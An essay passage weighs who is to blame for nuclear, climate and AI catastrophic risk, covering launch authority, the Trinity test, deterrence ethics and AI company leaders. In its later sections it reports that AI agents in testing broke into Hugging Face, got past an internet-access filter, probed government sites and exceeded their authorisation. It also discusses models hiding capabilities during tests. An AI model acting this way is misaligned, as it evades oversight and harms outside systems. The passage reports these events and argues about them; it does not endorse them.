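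A president who wanted to strike first, with no missiles on the way, would meet more resistance, because officers would have time to ask questions and involve others. He comes closest to deciding alone when responding to an attack, which is also when he has the least time to think. If he fired because of a false alarm, he would have a partial excuse, and the people who designed a system that gave him ten minutes would share the blame. The excuse depends on whether he could safely have waited. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, some experts think the combination of a single decision-maker and launch on warning creates the greatest risk of miscalculation. Defenders of the system reply that enough American weapons would survive an attack for the president to hold back. If they are right, the system is safer than its critics fear, but a president who fired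 too soon would have less of an excuse.

In two famous Soviet cases, an officer well below the top may have prevented a nuclear strike. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system showed one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov made a war less likely, but nobody can be sure that he prevented one, because he couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm.

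Accounts of Vasili Arkhipov's role in the Cuban missile crisis depend on disputed memories. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, was also on board and helped to calm him down. In the best-known version, the captain needed Arkhipov's consent to fire and didn't get it, though other accounts differ. Moscow hadn't ordered a strike, so the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon may have rested with a few exhausted men on the submarine.

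Someone in Petrov's position who passed on the alarm as genuine would have increased the risk of war, and to that extent would have shared authorship of that risk. In the American system, the order to launch still has only one author, because only the president can give it, although others can obstruct it.

### Other ways to divide the decision

American presidents have sometimes delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use them against bombers attacking the United States, and he later let some commanders respond to a major attack if they couldn't reach him. From 1957 to 1968, as Knight-Boyle recounts, standing orders provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The last known authority of this kind ended in 1992. Until 1997 some submarine crews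 that had lost contact with their commanders could still physically launch.

In Britain the prime minister decides, and makes part of the decision in advance. Each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the commanders of the four missile submarines, who may open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister can reportedly order retaliation, forbid it, put the submarine under an ally's command or leave the choice to the commander, who then becomes the author of the decision. A prime minister who orders retaliation this way does so in peacetime and can't use a ten-minute deadline as an excuse. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

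In Russia the president has the formal authority, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too, and outsiders disagree about whether the president needs one of them to agree. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), if the leadership had switched it on and nuclear explosions then cut off contact with the general staff, a few duty officers in a bunker could launch the remaining missiles. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior defence official reaffirmed in February 2026 that American policy is to keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons.

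Under rules India published in 2003, only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, a committee chaired by the prime minister, can authorise a nuclear strike. India also long kept its warheads separate from its missiles, so a launch needed the cooperation of whoever held each part. That may be changing, since SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026) estimates that India had 12 warheads deployed in January 2026, compared with none a year earlier.

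Members of Congress have tried to involve more people in the American decision. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would forbid spending on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike (Sirota quotes the main clause in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*). Any strike would count as a first strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. On a strict reading, this would also rule out launching on warning, before anything had landed. When Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* (2026) appeared, the bill had 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate but had not received a hearing.

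Another 2025 bill, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that this would give an unelected official something close to a veto, and that officials might argue during a crisis about whether the country was already under attack. She adds that presidents often use force without asking Congress. For example, the White House notified congressional leaders only shortly before strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026 (KIOS, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*, 2026). By November, more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, 2026).

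### Readiness and money

Nobody can launch a nuclear weapon unless others have built it and kept it ready. Decisions to build weapons and keep them ready are separate from the decision to launch, and far more people make them.

The president has the most influence over readiness. He can issue guidance on what nuclear strikes should achieve, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush ordered America's bombers off alert. But officials from several departments draft the guidance, military planners choose targets to fit it, and lawyers check the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems support the president's decision on nuclear use.

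Some former officials, including former defence secretary William Perry, want to take land-based missiles off alert so that no president can fire them on a false alarm. Weaver replies that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians switch them back on. He also fears that in a crisis Russia and the United States would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that the winner might be tempted to strike first. People like him help decide how quickly a president can start a nuclear war.

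Harry Truman's experience shows how much a leader can inherit. He learned of the atomic bomb only after becoming president in April 1945. Knight-Boyle describes a memorandum Truman read that month, in which General Leslie Groves, the director of the bomb project, assumed that the United States would use the weapon and wrote that the target had always been Japan. Groves also drafted the order to bomb, which the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved. Truman could have stopped the bombing and did not, so he shares the blame if it was wrong, but he was hardly the only person responsible.

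Building and funding the weapons involves the most people. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace institute, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had these warheads available for use:

| State | January 2025 | January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 |
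| India | 180 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 |

Several recent government decisions have changed the nuclear risk without anyone ordering a launch. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia has said it will keep to the main limits for now, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that in March President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and announced that France would stop publishing the total. A year earlier, Britain had decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs.

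The US Congress funds the country's nuclear arsenal. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $280 a year for each resident. Sentinel, the next land-based missile, will cost roughly 81% more than first projected, and SIPRI notes that officials dismissed apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives before approving it. Legislators can also withhold consent. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's main defence bill in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Members who vote for the arsenal every year therefore have some of the control that blame requires, though each has only one vote.

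*Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) counts 28 companies that maintain and produce American nuclear weapons, and argues that a few powerful institutions create most catastrophic risk. Twenty-eight is a small number compared with the world's emitters, but the companies employ many people and build what the government orders. Voters and taxpayers have even less individual influence. A taxpayer who objects to the arsenal can't legally withhold her $280, so she has a better excuse for contributing than most motorists have for driving for pleasure.

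Some governments that have no nuclear weapons help to sustain demand for other countries' arsenals. The United States has long extended nuclear protection to more than 30 allies and partners, according to Chomsky's *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 42 countries that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, at least 33 of which have none of their own.

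### The Trinity test

A few people once accepted a possible risk to everyone on earth without any president ordering a strike. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations convinced most of them that it couldn't. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues examined the question further and found ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling more work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, stresses that the test still went ahead in July 1945.

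The report is dated 1946, so no one who approved the test can have seen its final version, but the worry was older. Enrico Fermi offered bets at the test site on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, though he may have been joking. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been a real chance. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

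The atmosphere could not have ignited, but how much blame the physicists deserve depends on what they had reason to believe at the time. If Bethe's calculations left no serious doubt, the physicists did little wrong in this respect. Anyone who believed the chance was close to Compton's limit and went ahead did something like pulling the trigger of a revolver that turned out to be empty. The war with Japan gave the physicists a reason to hurry, though Germany, whose bomb they had originally feared, had already surrendered.

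The people who built the bomb also asked almost nobody's permission. Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent fits large projects, because giving every affected person a veto would prohibit nearly all such projects. He thinks AI companies need democratic consent instead. The bomb project's secrecy ruled out democratic consent too, so a small group decided for everyone.

### Whether the standing risk is wrong

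The Trinity test lasted a moment, but the risk of nuclear war has continued for decades. Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, published an estimate of its size in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He considered only wars that grow out of something like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted three events in fifty years that could have led to such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and assumed that one in three does. He put the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war in the same range. The yearly probability of full-scale war is then between

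0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

and

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or between 0.02% and 0.5%. The last two factors are guesses, and the method leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm in calm times. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't settle which end is nearer the truth. Even at 0.5% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years would be about two in three.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. Multiplying that figure by Hellman's range gives between 1 million and 25 million expected deaths a year. Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne, applied to the world's carbon dioxide emissions of about 40 billion tonnes a year, gives nine million deaths. Both results are very rough, but they give no reason to think that nuclear war, which a single decision could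 start, is a much greater risk than climate change, which billions of people contribute to.

Douglas Lackey argued in *Missiles and Morals* (1982) that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. A disarmed America might suffer a nuclear attack, but he thought a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than an all-out exchange. Three years later, in *Immoral Risks*, he added that deterrence wrongs innocent people by exposing them to a danger they never agreed to. This objection is strongest for people in countries that neither own nuclear weapons nor rely on an ally's for protection. They impose no similar risk on anyone, so the nuclear powers can't appeal to reciprocity.

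The theologian Paul Ramsey had made a related point by imagining a holiday weekend when nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. The scheme would save lives but still be monstrous. Michael Walzer answered that people under nuclear threat, unlike the babies, go about their lives freely, though he too considered the threat immoral.

Robert Goodin's *Nuclear Disarmament as a Moral Certainty* (1985) objects to deterrence as a gamble at unknown odds. Nobody can show that the threat of retaliation will keep working, so he thinks governments should prefer a policy that makes nuclear catastrophe impossible. But one country's disarmament doesn't make it impossible, because other states would keep their weapons and the country that disarmed could build new ones.

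Gregory Kavka started from the same uncertainty and defended deterrence. He thought the United States risked two disasters, nuclear war and Soviet domination. Nobody could put reliable numbers on them, but he judged that disarmament was more likely to lead to domination than deterrence was to lead to war, and that it was reasonable to choose the policy less likely to end in disaster. He also rejected the principle that threatening large numbers of innocent people is always wrong. He thought such a threat is wrong when it is out of proportion to the danger it prevents.

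Kavka's conclusion depends on how likely each disaster is and on their being comparably bad. If a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, it is hard to see foreign domination as comparably bad. The Soviet Union also no longer exists, and supporters of deterrence now have other threats in mind. The *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly and Thom Tillis, credits the American deterrent with helping to prevent war between major powers for more than seventy years and with making allies less inclined to build their own bombs. Nobody can check this by rerunning those seventy years without the weapons. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Pakistan's arsenal didn't prevent the attack, but fear of nuclear war may be why the fighting stayed limited.

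Knight-Boyle suspects that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons while they exist, because every alternative she examines has serious drawbacks. She means this as a criticism of the policymakers who accept the weapons, and concludes that only eliminating the weapons would remove the risk. A president who launched without good reason would bear most of the blame for the launch. But the people who paid for the missiles, built them and kept them on alert also helped create the risk that some president will do so. Whether they acted wrongly depends mostly on whether deterrence prevents more harm than it risks, and knowing that only one person can give the order doesn't help answer that question.

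## The case that AI's few decision-makers are more clearly culpable

A president who orders a nuclear strike uses weapons that other people designed, paid for and kept ready, in some cases before he took office. The head of an AI company has less opportunity to share the blame. The same small group usually raises the money for a new model, approves its training and decides whether to release it, and everyone in it chose to enter the industry. If these people know what they are risking and could stop, they seem much more blameworthy than someone who adds to climate change by driving for pleasure.

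### How few they are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single Capabilities Index. Every model that set a new high score on the index, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up. He bases this partly on revenue, which is a poor guide to what a model can do.

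Three companies is about the lowest count anyone could defend. A record shows who reached a level of ability first, but if that level is dangerous, a company that reaches it a year later also creates a danger, so Meta, xAI and China's DeepSeek may also belong on the list. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refers to "a sizable number of actors" who can build powerful AI, though any one developer has an interest in thinking the number is large. Even a generous count of companies would probably stay in the tens.

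Within each company, even fewer people make the final decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff reviews the safety evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's policy that year gave the equivalent decision to its chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer. Companies publish less about who approves a training run, though a project that expensive can hardly start against the chief executive's wishes.

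There is good evidence that few people decide whether to train and release the most capable models. OpenAI's rule even specifies who accepts the remaining risk, which is roughly what Dennis Thompson recommended as a remedy for the problem of many hands. Whether investors, governments and customers also share authorship of the risk is a separate question.

### What they have said about the danger

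In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote the post before OpenAI existed, so he can't say that he learned of the danger only after committing himself to the company.

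In an interview the same year, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) gives a slightly shorter version of the remark than *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025). It sounds at least partly like a joke, but Altman also said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

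In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei put the risk at between 10% and 25% in an interview that year, according to Häggström, the critic who compared AI development with the Trinity test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and calls building the technology too fast "reckless". Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, quotes him as worrying that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

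Amodei also writes in the essay that if a slowdown gained even a year or two for safety work, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). If he is right, much of the present risk is avoidable. People who know of a danger are more to blame if they see a way to reduce it and haven't taken it. Amodei would no doubt answer that he was publicly asking for the slowdown, and that one company can't bring it about alone.

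Some people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Alberto mentions readers who took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. If the leaders exaggerate, their statements are weaker evidence of what they foresee. But exaggerating would not excuse them, because they would have misled the public about a matter of life and death. And if blame depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, their private beliefs matter less than the evidence available to them.

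That evidence is disputed. Torres, for example, is quite sceptical of the arguments that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction. But the premise about foresight requires only that developers know their models might contribute to a catastrophe. They have said so repeatedly for more than ten years, and it is hard to think of another industry whose leaders have so often told the public that their product might kill everyone.

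### Whether they can stop

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work they could have continued, which counts against Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström compares the remark with one of Robert Oppenheimer's about scientific discovery. If it were literally true, nobody would have any control over AI and there would be little point in blaming anyone for it.

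In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

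OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

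A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. In November Amodei followed his first essay with proposed principles for AI legislation and a list of voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. He argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

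OpenAI and Anthropic presented the pauses as their own decisions. A company can evidently stop a training run or withhold a finished model, even when this costs it money. Once its leaders have done so, they can't easily describe the next training run as something that merely happened. Individuals can also refuse, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic that September.

But the pauses are weaker evidence that a company could stop building frontier models altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after something had gone wrong, and the pauses whose length is known lasted only weeks. A chief executive who proposed to stop for good might well lose his investors or his job. Thompson would probably say that such an executive still has a choice, though an unpleasant one.

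Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would prevent customers from misusing it, but would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was running itself. To control all of the danger, a company must also be able to stop training and internal use, and the events of 2026 suggest that it can.

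AI company leaders have well-established control over their own companies, but not over the total risk, since Altman reportedly told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down but feared its competitors would not want to coordinate.

### The taxi and the bridge

People knowingly and freely impose risks all the time, often with good reason, so none of this makes the developers' conduct wrong. Häggström argues that the developers don't have a good enough reason, beginning with an example about a taxi.

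Häggström asks you to imagine sitting in the back of a car with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. You work out that the jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. You say no, of course. Häggström compares this to the decision Altman faced in August 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. The release would also serve a good purpose, giving millions of people a very useful product, but Häggström thinks it carried some risk of an AI that would seize control of the world or kill everyone.

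Häggström points out several differences between the cases, all of which he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passengers know their probability, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the one for GPT-5. AI could do far more good, and it puts far more lives at risk. The driver also asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people he may be endangering.

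He is surely right about permission. But greater benefits count in favour of going ahead, perhaps heavily, since almost anything is a better reason to run a risk than saving five minutes. The lack of a reliable probability may be a reason for caution when the worst outcome is irreversible, but it also means that the true figure could be far below 1%.

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to worry about. He would not object to a model with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of ending civilisation, because he probably takes a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses the street. (A wrong turn by a driver in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.) One in a million is different. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

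8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

He calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he doesn't think the calculation proves that releasing the model would be wrong. Decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The classic example of how such reasoning can mislead is Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, which weighs a small chance of infinite reward against a modest sacrifice.

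Counting people who might live in the future would make the number much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested, on assumptions he considers conservative, that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström sympathises with this reasoning but considers it unnecessary, because the danger to people alive now is reason enough to worry.

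The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. His own was 2%, which he defended by arguing that AI might save us from the many other things that could wipe out humanity. Häggström gives no figure but says his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

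He also warns against applying the 2% to each new model. If it were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The probability that humanity survives n such releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 34 releases that is about 50.3%, and after 35 it is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493,

so extinction has become more likely than survival. To keep the total over 35 releases down to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

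The calculation assumes that each release carries a new 2% risk, however well the earlier ones went, which may be too pessimistic. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether a shared training method is safe, and the first ten models cause no trouble, the eleventh is probably safer than we first thought. But each new model is also more capable than earlier ones, so their good behaviour may be weak evidence that it is safe. Either way, a company that judges each release in isolation will underestimate the risk the whole industry is creating.

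### Tests and ignorance

Developers could reply that the taxi driver acts on impulse, while developers test a model before releasing it. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's testing rules, from 2023. Testers rated a model's ability to break into computers, help make weapons of mass destruction, persuade people and act on its own. Each ability was rated from low to critical, and the highest rating determined what OpenAI could do with the model.

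He doubts that such tests will work once models are really dangerous. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a released model will meet. A clever enough model may notice the test and hide what it can do, so testers can trust the results only if they can trust the model. They also have to run the model before they know whether that is safe. The attack on Hugging Face, about a year after he wrote this, began during a test.

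Häggström titles this part of his essay "The bankruptcy of AI evals", which goes too far. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests had found, so evals can reveal a fault and change a decision. But finding one fault is poor evidence that no better-hidden fault remains. He also notes that OpenAI, in its technical report on GPT-4, judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, and called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway, as the physicists had gone ahead with the Trinity test.

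If a model caused a disaster in a way no test had revealed, its developers would probably plead that nobody could have known. Some legal scholars have considered whether people should bear less responsibility when an AI system breaks the law, because nobody can predict its full capabilities at the design stage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reject this idea. Designers know they can't predict the effects, and in their view someone who goes ahead despite a grave risk "should incur heightened responsibility".

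Suppose John presses a button on a gym wall and injures Mary. He has an excuse if he honestly mistook the button for a light switch. Suppose instead that he finds a panel of unlabelled buttons, believes that one of them might kill somebody, and presses one to see what it does. He still doesn't know what will happen, but his ignorance no longer excuses him because he was aware of it.

Druzin and colleagues focus mainly on states, which they think have a duty under the right to life to regulate AI. They draw on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against grave and irreversible harm. They concede that international human rights law places no direct duty on private companies. A state might prosecute developers after a disaster, but only if people survived it. They also think developers should have to prove that their products are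 safe, because developers have most of the information about the danger. But they admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Their claim about heightened responsibility is therefore more useful as a moral argument than as a statement of current law.

This argument also needs a limit, since all research has effects that researchers can't predict. We don't blame a drug company for not knowing a new drug's side effects if it first tests the drug on a few volunteers and stops if they fall ill. People seem to owe more care when they know that they can't predict the effects of what they do. An AI company can also start with a small group of customers, but if the danger is that a model escapes its developers' control, even a small trial may put everyone at risk.

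### Whose permission

Volunteers in a drug trial have also agreed to take part. Häggström doubts that this kind of consent can be extended to AI, since giving everyone a veto would block nearly every large project. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, says that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because people couldn't opt out.

Häggström wants AI companies to have democratic consent, which would require elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters who understood it. He says we have neither. He thinks the companies would need this consent even if catastrophe were impossible, because their plans would transform work and most of the rest of life. He cites polls suggesting that a majority in Western countries would like to slow the race to superintelligence.

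Democratic consent also raises the question of which electorate should give it. Alberto recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump said no. Even if this meant that an elected president had accepted the risk for his country, few Americans can have voted for him for that reason, and Americans make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

In a related objection to Amodei's plan, Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. A few executives who agree to slow down are still deciding for everyone else. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that the people who build AI have unrepresentative moral views. It says many lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. On that theory, it could be right to replace humans with machines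 that enjoy life more.

The evidence for this charge is thin, consisting largely of personal ties to the effective altruism movement and one researcher's estimate that roughly a tenth of the people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than us. The commentary acknowledges that possibly none of the people it names endorse extinction. A simpler worry is that people who stand to gain a fortune or a place in history from a technology will accept more risk than people who only have to live with it, whatever their moral views.

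The lack of consent counts against AI developers, but it only partly distinguishes them from emitters, since a farmer in Bangladesh hasn't agreed to other people's driving either. An AI company could submit its plans to a regulator or ask for a public vote, whereas a single driver has no practical way to seek consent.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for dealing with AI's dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to loss of control, and experts rated only those they knew about. For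 each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on both vulnerability and responsibility.

| Actor | Typical median for vulnerability | Typical median for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | not summarised | 4–5 |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |

AI users were about as vulnerable as the affected public, and the experts assigned them at most moderate responsibility. One participant wrote that developers are primarily responsible because they decide a model's design, which directly affects the risks. Another thought governments were even more responsible than companies because protecting the public is their job.

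The survey defined responsibility by combining an actor's obligation to address a risk, its capability to do so and its causal influence on the harm, so these scores don't establish who is to blame. Obligation and capability concern who ought to fix a problem. A fire brigade has a strong obligation to put out a fire and the equipment to do it, but that doesn't mean it started the fire. Governments scored as highly as developers, presumably because they too have the obligation and capability to act. Causal influence is closer to blame, but Saeri and colleagues asked for a single score and acknowledge that they can't separate the three parts.

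The panel may not represent expert opinion well. Some members nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who study AI's risks may worry about them more than others do. The researchers also note that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not resolve it. The study is good evidence that specialists want developers and governments to act, but weak evidence that developers are culpable.

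Saeri and colleagues point out that the people most exposed to the risks are not those most able to reduce them, which bears on blame. The same is true of aviation and medicine, where strict rules and legal liability give companies a reason to protect the public. The researchers describe comparable rules for AI as "nascent or absent". Extinction is an exception, because AI executives would die along with everyone else. They are still accepting that risk on other people's behalf, though, and they stand to gain far more than others if things go well.

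### Developers and drivers

Whether AI's decision-makers are more clearly culpable also depends on how much risk emitters impose. Daniel Bressler's central estimate is that an average American's lifetime emissions cause 0.29 deaths. Releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause as many expected deaths as the lifetime emissions of about 28,000 average Americans, or roughly nine years of running an average American coal plant. Even at this low probability, the executive who approves the release imposes vastly more risk than any commuter, though not vastly more than the owner of several coal plants.

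At the same probability, he may have a better justification than the commuter. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If a new model led to treatments that prevented one in a thousand of those deaths for a single year, it would save 60,000 people, compared with 8,000 expected deaths at that probability. A Sunday drive has no comparable benefit. Someone who distrusts this calculation can still accept that curing disease is a more serious reason to take a risk than enjoying the countryside.

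The justification weakens quickly as the probability rises. At Aaronson's 2%, the expected toll is 160 million deaths, more than the world has from all causes in two and a half years. Only enormous benefits or a large reduction in other threats to human survival could outweigh that. Aaronson hopes for the second. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% may include disasters that most people would survive, but even if extinction made up only a tenth of the 10% risk, the expected toll would still be 80 million.

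The accusation is most serious for developers who believe their own warnings. A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny has a fair defence, though he would have to explain why he signed the 2023 statement. Those who think the danger is large need to show that the world is safer with their company in the race than without it. Amodei makes roughly this argument when he says that Anthropic has tried to make AI companies compete on safety, and that refusing to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian governments.

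## The case that climate change also has few authors

Commuters can burn petrol only because somebody decided to drill for oil, and far fewer people make that decision than drive cars. If a few dozen organisations produce most of the world's fossil fuel, their leaders may be a better comparison for the heads of AI companies than commuters are. Having few decision-makers would then not distinguish AI from climate change.

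### Agents of doom

Luke Kemp, who researches societal collapse, argued for this view in *Agents of Doom*, a 2021 BBC article. According to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), he traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, which he called "secretive, unchecked, power". He repeated the claim in the Burlington Gazette interview *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, where he denied that humanity as a whole creates these threats and blamed small, rich groups such as the fossil fuel industry, big tech and the military-industrial complex.

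FJehn restated Kemp's argument in 2026. Earlier researchers studying who might destroy the world had focused on people with a motive, such as apocalyptic cults, but those who looked for a group with both the motive and the means found none. Large institutions have the means, and although they don't want a catastrophe, they accept the danger because they seek profit and have competitors. On climate change, FJehn adds that around 100 producers account for most carbon dioxide emissions, that the United States, the European Union and China have together emitted more than half of the historical total, and that six countries hold 80% of fossil fuel reserves.

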